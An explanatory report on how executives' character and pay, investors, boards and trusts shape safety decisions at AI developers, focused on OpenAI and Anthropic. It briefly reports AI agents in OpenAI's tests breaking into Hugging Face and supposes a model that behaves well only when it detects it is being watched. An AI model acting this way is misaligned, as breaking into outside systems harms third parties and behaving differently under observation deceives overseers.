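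### Judging one person by a warning sign

Executives with a warning sign can have twice the usual risk of misconduct and still be unlikely to commit it. Suppose that 3% of all executives commit serious misconduct in a given year, and that the rate is 6% among those with some warning sign. Of 100 executives with the sign, 94 would commit no serious misconduct that year. The actual data on Ashley Madison users are similar. Their companies had a yearly risk of about 11%, so roughly 89 in 100 had no lawsuit or misstatement in a given year.

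Such a sign also misses most of the people who do something wrong. If 20 of 1,000 executives have it, they would account for an expected 1.2 cases a year, and the other 980 for 29.4. Replacing all 20 with people who lack the sign would prevent 0.6 of those 30.6 cases, or about 2%.

The sign becomes more useful over a longer period. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one offence in ten years is 46% for an executive with the sign and 26% for one without it. A board choosing someone to run a company for a decade therefore has some reason to consider the sign, along with everything else it knows about the candidate. But even over ten years, an outsider who predicted an executive's misconduct from the sign alone would be wrong more often than right.

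Past conduct in the same kind of work is better evidence of future misconduct than someone's private life. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which financial advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely to offend as other advisers. For the head of an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be how they responded to earlier safety warnings and whether they kept their promises about testing. Even if a bad record raised the chance of offending in a given year from 3% to 15%, 85 of 100 people with such a record would not offend that year.

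### Chief executives who pollute less near home

Executives differ in character, company and pay contract, so comparing them cannot fully separate the effects of character from those of pay. *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies* largely avoids this problem by comparing factories that have the same chief executive. Toxic pollution was about 30% lower at factories near the chief executive's home town, and places with more of these factories had healthier residents. The chief executive's pay contract is the same for every factory, so the likely reasons for the lower pollution are attachment to the place and a wish to be well thought of there.

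An earlier draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, estimated a smaller difference of 20%. It covered 6,120 factories belonging to 485 US companies from 1992 to 2019. The factories near the CEO's hometown changed their materials and processes to create less waste, and recycled more of the rest. They had more staff and sales than the other factories, so lower production does not explain why they polluted less.

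The draft also reports that when a chief executive from one state succeeded one from another, factories in the departing executive's home state then emitted about 50% more for their size, compared with similar factories of the same company. Factories in the new executive's home state became cleaner. A company might hire a local chief executive because it already plans to clean up in that state, but it is unlikely to replace one in order to pollute more in the state where they grew up.

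The effect was strongest at companies with poor environmental records overall. Their chief executives apparently knew how to run cleaner factories but paid to do so mainly where they cared about the people living nearby. This is discouraging for AI, because a developer's mistakes can harm strangers anywhere in the world, and only the most severe accidents would be sure to reach an executive's family and friends.

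Pay can weaken the effect of this kind of personal concern. Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker (2025) also found lower emissions near chief executives' birthplaces, and the effect was strongest where the chief executive had weaker pay incentives. For example, suppose a filter costs $1 million, and the chief executive would give up $20,000 of their own money to spare their home town the pollution. An executive who owns 1% of the company bears $10,000 of the cost and installs the filter, but one who owns 5% bears $50,000 and doesn't, despite caring just as much about the town.

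The draft uses a change in US tax law to test this. In 2003 Congress cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15%. Executives with many shares could then keep more of any profit their company paid out, so spending that profit on cleaner factories cost them more. Emissions from factories in their home towns then rose relative to emissions from the company's other factories. The home-town effect was weaker at companies with better governance and more stock market analysts following them.

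Supervision is good for shareholders because it stops executives from spending company money on personal causes, but it means more pollution for the neighbours. Close supervision by an AI developer's owners could also leave outsiders worse off if the owners care less about them than the chief executive does.

### Share options for executives and staff

A share option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Its holder gains if the share price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below the fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and will stay there if it runs a safety test. Skipping the test gives a 90% chance that they rise to $110 and a 10% chance that an accident makes them worthless. A share would then be worth $99 on average, so a shareholder should want the test. But an executive with an option to buy at $100 gets an average of $9 if the company skips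 the test and nothing if it runs it.

Options that have already gained a lot of value work more like ordinary shares. Someone who can buy at $5 has a gain of $95, and skipping the test would reduce it to $94.50 on average. The temptation to skip it is therefore greatest just after a company grants options at the current share price, and smaller for early employees of an AI developer that has since become very valuable.

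*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more product recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in stock options. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, since a careful company may recall a faulty product that a careless one would leave on sale. Boards may also grant more options when they want a company to launch products quickly, in which case the options would be only part of the cause. Still, the result fits the evidence from coal mines, where serious violations clearly rose only at newly listed companies that paid their chief executives bonuses.

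Options can also affect whether ordinary employees report wrongdoing. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting their finances. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistle-blower. All of these companies were accused of misreporting, so a lack of wrongdoing to report can't easily explain the difference.

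The likely reason is that a report would cost the employees money. If an engineer holds $2 million of shares and a public warning would cut the price by a quarter, speaking up would cost them $500,000, even if nobody retaliates. Staff at the leading AI developers often hold large stakes, and they are among the few people who can see a safety shortcut as it happens. But a safety researcher may be more willing than an accountant to accept that loss, especially if the researcher joined the company because they were worried about AI.

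### Whether boards choose risk-takers

Character could predict misconduct without causing it. A board that wants fast growth may look for a chief executive who ignores obstacles, and the company might have taken the same risks under anyone else. Economists have long disputed how much of a chief executive's apparent style comes from the executive and how much reflects the board's choice.

In *Toxic Biases in CEO Selection*, Rau, Wu and Ieong (2025) studied managers who had been exposed to pollution early in life, which they link to excessive optimism in adulthood. Companies were more likely to promote these managers to chief executive. The companies that did so had already expanded capacity and stretched their finances. Once in charge, the managers borrowed more and bought more unrelated businesses, with worse returns. These effects reversed when such a chief executive died suddenly, which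 suggests that the results depended on the person as well as the board's plans.

If boards mistake lucky gambles for skill, they will keep promoting people who underestimate danger. An AI developer's board could easily make this mistake, because a manager who releases models early without an accident looks more capable than one who waits. The owners would then share responsibility for the risks these managers take, even if they never asked anyone to take them.

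### Whether culture matters more

Another possibility is that dishonest companies attract dishonest people at every level, and the chief executive is just the most visible of them. If so, other senior executives' use of Ashley Madison should also predict corporate misconduct. Griffin and colleagues studied 159 such executives who had paid for the website and found no relationship. Among financial advisers, an individual's use of the website predicted misconduct, but the level of use across the firm did not.

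Other evidence points to a larger role for culture. The luxury-goods results suggest that chief executives can loosen controls throughout a company. *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) also links weak culture, as measured by employees' ratings of their companies, to inaccurate accounts. But financial trouble could explain both, since it may lower employees' ratings and also gives a company more reason to misreport.

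*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), the leading review of the subject, combined more than 30 years of research and found that misconduct depends on the person, the decision and the workplace. People are more likely to choose wrongly if they are more willing to manipulate others, or if their workplace encourages selfishness or fails to enforce its own rules. They are also more likely to do so when the harm seems small, the victims are far away or others disagree about whether the act is wrong. AI developers often face such decisions, since the people at risk are strangers and experts disagree about the danger. Even a decent executive at a well-run developer may therefore find a safety shortcut easy to justify.

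Executives also influence how their staff behave. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) combined 12 studies, with 6,892 participants in total, of wrongdoing that employees commit to help their organisation, such as the manipulation of emissions tests at Volkswagen. Unethical leadership had a correlation of about 0.28 with such behaviour and accounted for roughly 8% of the differences in it between employees. Many of the studies were surveys, few concerned chief executives, and there were signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The true link may be smaller, but even a smaller link would give an owner a reason to look beyond the chief executive to the managers who run testing teams.

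### Recklessness with a sincere purpose

Most research on executives' character concerns fraud, and people who commit fraud usually know they are deceiving someone. The head of an AI developer may instead rush out a model because they believe it will save lives, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor win. A criminal record or an affair is little help in predicting that kind of mistake.

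In the shortcut condition, even someone who cares almost as much about others as about themselves can take a dangerous shortcut if they underestimate the risk. In the earlier example, tests costing $100 million reduced the risk of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. An executive who bears a tenth of the harm and gives the rest full weight (*b* = 0.1, *a* = 0.9) would run the tests if they knew the size of that reduction, but would skip them if they thought it was less than 0.2 points. For such a person, a realistic estimate of *d* matters more than a higher *a*, and pay or punishment may do little to correct a mistaken estimate.

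The study of optimistic managers is therefore closer to the problem at AI developers than the studies of fraud, although it measured financial risks and not safety. *Moral Licensing at the Top* (Bouwman and Indriawan, 2025) found that companies polluted about 14% more after their chief executive won a prestigious award. Bouwman and Indriawan suggest that people who feel they have proved their goodness allow themselves to behave worse. This explanation is uncertain, because chief executives may also win awards when their companies are expanding, and expansion can increase pollution. The finding is still a reason to check executives' decisions even when they have a reputation for responsibility.

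### What owners can do about executives

An owner who wants a careful developer can ask an executive candidate's former colleagues how the candidate handled bad news. Pay is easier to observe and change than character. Owners can avoid bonuses tied to launch dates, and can pay executives in shares they must hold for years, so that they lose money too if an accident destroys the company's value. For harm that falls entirely on outsiders, a fixed salary may be safer, because an executive who gains nothing from a shortcut needs only a little concern for others to refuse it.

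The threat of dismissal deters executives from taking shortcuts only if owners can detect the shortcuts and have the power to dismiss them. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have enough votes to prevent their own dismissal, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out. Where nobody can remove the chief executive, a developer's safety depends more heavily on that person's judgement, which research on character can predict only weakly.

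The power to dismiss an executive can also make a developer less safe. Owners who care mainly about profit may replace a cautious chief executive with a bolder one, and cautious executives who expect this may take shortcuts to keep their jobs.

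## OpenAI, a nonprofit that needed investors

Outside investors have changed OpenAI a great deal, even though they have never had the power to choose its directors. OpenAI needed their money because frontier models cost far more than donors were willing to give.

### From donations to capped profits

Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, partly because they feared that one person or company might control advanced AI. By 2017 they had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, but the others refused, and he left the board in 2018 after giving OpenAI $38 million.

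OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how the nonprofit's board still governed everything and investors accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also promised that they would not profit from licences to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

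The cap did little to encourage caution. An investor who paid $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Until the stake reached that value, the investor gained from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder would. The cap therefore didn't change *s* in the shortcut condition, except in the unlikely case that OpenAI became enormously profitable. It limited investors' share of the proceeds from a transformative technology, but it gave nobody a reason to accept another month of testing.

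Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Observers believe that much of this came as credits for Microsoft's cloud services, so OpenAI's biggest investor was also its main supplier. Staff moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm and received shares in it.

### Why the board could not keep Altman out

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later according to Stokel-Walker, or two days later according to Fan and Nguyen, and most of the directors who had dismissed him then left.

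The law supported the board. Directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and OpenAI's directors had no shareholders who could vote them out. In general, only another director or a state attorney general could have sued them.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the board's defeat to the power of "superstakeholders", its term for scarce staff and a cloud provider with claims on future profits. When a shareholder who dislikes a board's decision sells, the company keeps its engineers and computers. OpenAI's board could choose who ran the company, but could not ensure that it would keep its engineers, who could leave, or its computers, which Microsoft controlled. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

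The shares gave both groups a financial reason to use this power. During the crisis, outside investors were withdrawing from a planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. A sale completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million after Altman's return, and might have been worth nothing if the board had refused to reinstate him. Even employees who agreed with the board therefore had a reason to sign the letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft's job offers made signing less risky.

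According to the chapter, employees paid only a salary and suppliers paid in cash usually prefer a stable company to a risky one. OpenAI paid in equity because young companies have little else to offer. Its need for money thus created the groups that later overruled its board.

Apart from their shares and any loyalty to Altman, staff had reason to revolt because their employer seemed about to collapse and bringing Altman back was the quickest way to save it. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened.

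An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal, Stokel-Walker reports. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review, and OpenAI published only a summary of it, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old directors had acted within their authority and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

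The board's trust in Altman is hard to separate from safety, because part-time directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The dismissal is much better evidence that the board could not enforce any decision that staff and Microsoft strongly opposed than that investors overturned a safety decision. The evidence that investors did so is poor because nobody has identified a particular model or test that the dispute was about.

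The chapter considers two ways to reduce this pressure. A developer could pay staff in shares whose number depends on avoiding accidents and meeting safety goals over three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and the worst harms might appear long after staff received the shares. A developer could also borrow cheaply on the condition that the debt turns into shares if it abandons its mission. The new shares would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change. The company could also use the loan to pay staff in cash. Lenders would be hard to find, though, because few people with billions to invest will accept a low return for the sake of a mission.

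### The conditions investors set

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024. Reuters reported that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not turn into a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

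OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Unlike Amazon's IPO condition of 2026, SoftBank's condition put $20 billion in funding at risk until OpenAI met it. The restructuring is the clearest example of OpenAI's investors getting a change they had paid for.

The investors won uncapped profit rights, but California and Delaware preserved the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's first plan would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business. After the two states' attorneys general investigated, OpenAI replaced it with a plan that kept the nonprofit in charge. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then said his office would "not be in court opposing" the new plan, according to Fortune (2025).

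The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received 26% of the shares and Microsoft 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The remaining 47% went to employees and other investors.

The foundation's share may have shrunk since then. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in a deal that valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, calculated that if OpenAI issued new shares for all the new money, the older shares now make up 730/852 of the company, and the foundation's share has fallen from 26% to 22.3%.

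The foundation's control rests on a separate class of shares, so owning a smaller percentage of OpenAI would not weaken it. The stake matters more for the foundation's motives. At the end of 2025, its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026; Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026, quoting the New York Times). If halting a release cut the holding's value by a tenth, the foundation would have nearly $17 billion less to spend on curing diseases or protecting people from AI, so its directors could sincerely believe that a quick launch serves the charity.

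### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the promises OpenAI made in return for the state's agreement not to object. Delaware secured almost the same promises. The table lists the main ones and what outsiders knew about them by autumn 2026, mostly from Not For Private Gain.

| Promise | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
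|---|---|
| Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them | In force |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | In the company's charter, but OpenAI has not said which decisions count as safety and security |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it | The committee had formally requested two delays by May 2026 |
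| The committee's chair and at least one more director sit only on the foundation's board | Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano became the second such director in September 2026 |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | No sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report by September 2026 |

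The rule about safety decisions goes further than the balancing that ordinary public benefit law requires, because it excludes investors' profits from the decision. In the shortcut condition, this sets *s* to zero. Competition can still influence the decision, since a director may argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor reach AGI first, which would harm humanity and so count against the mission.

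The safety committee's power is the strongest of the promises, and some evidence suggests the committee uses it. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in court in May 2026 about the two formal requests. He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony weakens an objection from Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or for how long, so the committee may have prevailed only when little money was at stake.

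The committee's members are part-time directors who see a model late in the process. According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI employees first assesses the risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee without its own staff has to rely largely on what those employees tell it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

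Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*. Delaware required only two to stay off it (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of ten foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The two directors who joined in July 2026 both run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

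Some of the foundation's protections depend on its board's willingness to keep them. The board can give up the shares that carry the foundation's control, although it must notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the same critics called the final restructuring a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

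None of these promises removes the leverage that defeated the board in 2023, since staff still own shares and OpenAI still rents its computers. But the safety committee's power to halt a release is milder than the old board's power to dismiss Altman, and it should be easier to use, because employees who would resign over the loss of a chief executive are unlikely to resign over a six-week delay to a model.

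### Musk's lawsuit and the postponed IPO

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity" by shifting its staff and technology into a business that enriched insiders. He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and now wanted to hurt a competitor.

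In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jury ruled only on timing (The Decoder, 2026), so no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The case also shows how hard it is for anyone but a state official to enforce a nonprofit's purpose, since even a founder who had donated millions lost before the court reached the merits.

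An IPO would be the next large change in OpenAI's ownership. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Altman ruled one out for that year, citing AI safety. He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman was considering the same delay in the hope of a higher valuation.

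By December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), while it tried to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than expected. The delay is weak evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of its owners' interests, because a company that can raise money privately gives up little by waiting. Altman may well have meant what he said about safety.

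Going public would not automatically end the foundation's control of OpenAI, because the company needs the foundation's approval to create other shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both this control and the safety committee's contract would remain in place.

### Safety decisions beside the changes in ownership

If investors were the main cause of safety shortcuts at OpenAI, its decisions should have become less careful after they gained influence, and there should be evidence of what the investors asked for. The table lists the best-known decisions alongside events in OpenAI's ownership and funding.

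| Date | Ownership or funding | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Microsoft has committed $10 billion more that year | OpenAI promises a fifth of its computing power to a safety team |
| May 2024 | Altman has been back for six months | OpenAI dissolves the team, gives testers about a week for a new model and drops its exit agreements |
| April 2025 | SoftBank has just agreed to invest | Testers report having days instead of months, and OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework |
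| May 2026 | OpenAI has raised $122 billion two months earlier | OpenAI publishes a second, narrower framework |
| August 2026 | OpenAI is planning an IPO | OpenAI pauses part of its work on a new model |

#### Computing power for safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI far more capable than people. The power was to be used over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. Both of the team's leaders resigned that month. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

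The decisions of OpenAI's leaders are the best explanation. They made the promise and decided how to divide the computers between research and products. Microsoft supplied those computers, but no report suggests that it objected to the safety team's share. Competition probably contributed, since OpenAI could not use the chips that went to safety research to train or sell a competing model. But competition was already fierce when OpenAI made the promise.

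#### Exit agreements

Also in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars for some, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never done so, and released former employees from the agreements.

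These agreements silenced people who might have reported a weak test, though they did not weaken any test themselves. Share options alone seem to discourage whistle-blowers in other industries, and OpenAI's agreements added a direct penalty. Again, the best explanation is the company's leadership, because executives wrote and enforced the terms and could drop them within days once the public found out. Investors may have benefited from the silence, but there is no evidence that they asked for it. Competition explains little, since a promise never to criticise the company does not speed up a launch.

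#### Testing time

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to assess new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023.

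Competition is the most convincing explanation for the shorter testing. The Financial Times' sources blamed it, and OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. SoftBank had signed its agreement less than two weeks before the second report, but its condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, and testing had already become shorter a year earlier. A shorter testing period does not prove that the tests were worse. OpenAI said that automation had made them more efficient, and a small update to an existing model needs less testing than a new model. The reports about GPT-4o are more troubling, because some of the people who ran those tests thought the tests had been rushed.

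#### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to develop further. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, a month after the board crisis. A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Since this provision is explicitly a response to rivals, there is little need to explain it by pressure from investors.

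OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework. The new framework applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, whereas the older policy also covers those it uses only internally. Under the new framework, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, while the older policy provides for outside testing. The new framework also omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

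California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own published framework, which gives any developer a reason to promise less, whoever owns it. OpenAI's leaders made the choice in response to the law, which explains it better than investors or rivals do. The Preparedness Framework remained in effect, so whether the choice was also a safety shortcut depends on what OpenAI does in practice.

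In that older policy, OpenAI said it would review the text at least once a year, but by September 2026 the text was 17 months old and did not mention that the safety committee could halt a release. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for critically dangerous models before it built one. In August 2026 it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached that level in hacking, but the policy still lacked those safeguards. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's leaders neglected the policy, since updating it would have cost investors almost nothing.

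After AI agents in its tests broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused a significant share of its training and testing of Astra until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. This serious incident and the leaders' reaction to it explain the pause better than ownership does, since investors are unlikely to have asked for a delay while OpenAI was planning an IPO. The foundation's role is unclear because OpenAI has not said whether the safety committee asked for the pause.

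## Anthropic, a trust, its founders and public shareholders

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Anthropic sells profit rights to investors but lets a small trust choose most of its directors, and its founders did not put a nonprofit in charge. The company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026.

Anthropic (2026) announced that its IPO covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, bringing the total to nearly $120 billion. These shares gave their buyers very little power over Anthropic's decisions.

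### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the IPO, sets out five classes of share.

| Class | Holders | Profit rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
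| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders normally choose them. Public shareholders cannot elect anyone unless a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, in which case its votes follow those of the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Their special share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

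The trust has five seats. In October 2026 its four trustees were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

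The trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board since February 2026, but has not always used that right. One of its four seats was vacant from May until at least late October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the IPO let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. While that rule applied, the trust's three directors could not outvote Amodei and the other two directors chosen by shareholders.

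### Who can overrule the trust

The 2024 critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic's shareholders could apparently override the trust on terms the company had not published. The IPO documents were clearer. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site TechCrunch, the trust will continue after the founders' control ends unless 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it or the trust decides to withdraw with the board's approval.

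Staff provide a more immediate check. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister and also a founder, sits on the committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

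The designated seat could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. The founders choose three of the seven directors, so they need one more for a majority. If employees keep a director whom the trust wants to replace, and that director sides with the founders, the founders win four to three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders could not overrule it alone, because they have no vote in the employee ballot.

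Anthropic's charter and prospectus are public. In early October, loops noted that three other important documents were not: the agreement that governs the trust, a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose, and an investors' rights agreement. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's descriptions. Under the charter, the trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

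### A delay that would cost billions

Suppose testers find signs that a new model behaves well only when it detects that it is being watched. They ask for three more months, which would cost Anthropic $5 billion in profit.

The executives would probably make the first decision. According to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. The table shows who could then intervene.

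| Who | If the executives want to delay | If the executives want to release |
|---|---|---|
| Board | A majority can order the release or dismiss the chief executive | A majority can order the delay or dismiss the chief executive |
| Trust | Can replace its directors with people who favour release | Can replace its directors with people who favour delay |
| Founders, as shareholders | Choose three directors, one short of a majority | Choose three directors, one short of a majority |
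| Staff | Can threaten to leave, and may decide who holds the designated seat | Can threaten to leave, and may decide who holds the designated seat |
| Public shareholders | Can sell or sue, but not outvote the founders | Can sell or sue, but not outvote the founders |
| Suppliers with shares | Can use only their contracts | Can use only their contracts |

If Dario Amodei wanted the delay, an impatient investor would have little chance of stopping it. The investor could sue, but would probably lose. Selling the shares might lower their price, but would not change the board. A supplier could refuse to lend more money or deliver more chips only if its contract allowed it.

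The founders would also lose relatively little. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, so each would lose about $70 million of the $5 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who kept that pledge would personally lose about $14 million, from a holding worth around $20 billion at the IPO price. In the shortcut condition, the pledge lowers *s*. The loss could still matter to a founder who wants to donate as much as possible, or who thinks only a rich Anthropic can influence the industry.

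If Amodei wanted to release the model and the trust disagreed, the outcome would depend on what the trustees knew. They have received reports on models' abilities and safeguards before releases, but they work part-time and depend on staff to explain the results. Two directors chosen by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell has been a finance chief and a White House official. Both know how large organisations handle risk, but neither has a background in testing AI models.

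The trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive if all four of its seats were filled. But the founders could keep him on the board, and employees might threaten to leave with him, as OpenAI's employees did when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but this is true only if the trust can find directors willing to face such a revolt.

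### Refusing money from particular investors

One of Anthropic's largest early investors was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. FTX acquired roughly 8% of the company in 2021, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its bankruptcy managers took over the stake and sold most of it in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers.

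Bankman-Fried's dishonesty seems to have had no effect on Anthropic's safety work. An investor's character should matter only as far as the investor can influence decisions, and FTX could neither vote nor promise more money once it was bankrupt. The sale of FTX's stake raised a different problem, because Anthropic did not run the auction that would decide the next owners. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had still ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. A fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi bought a large part of the stake.

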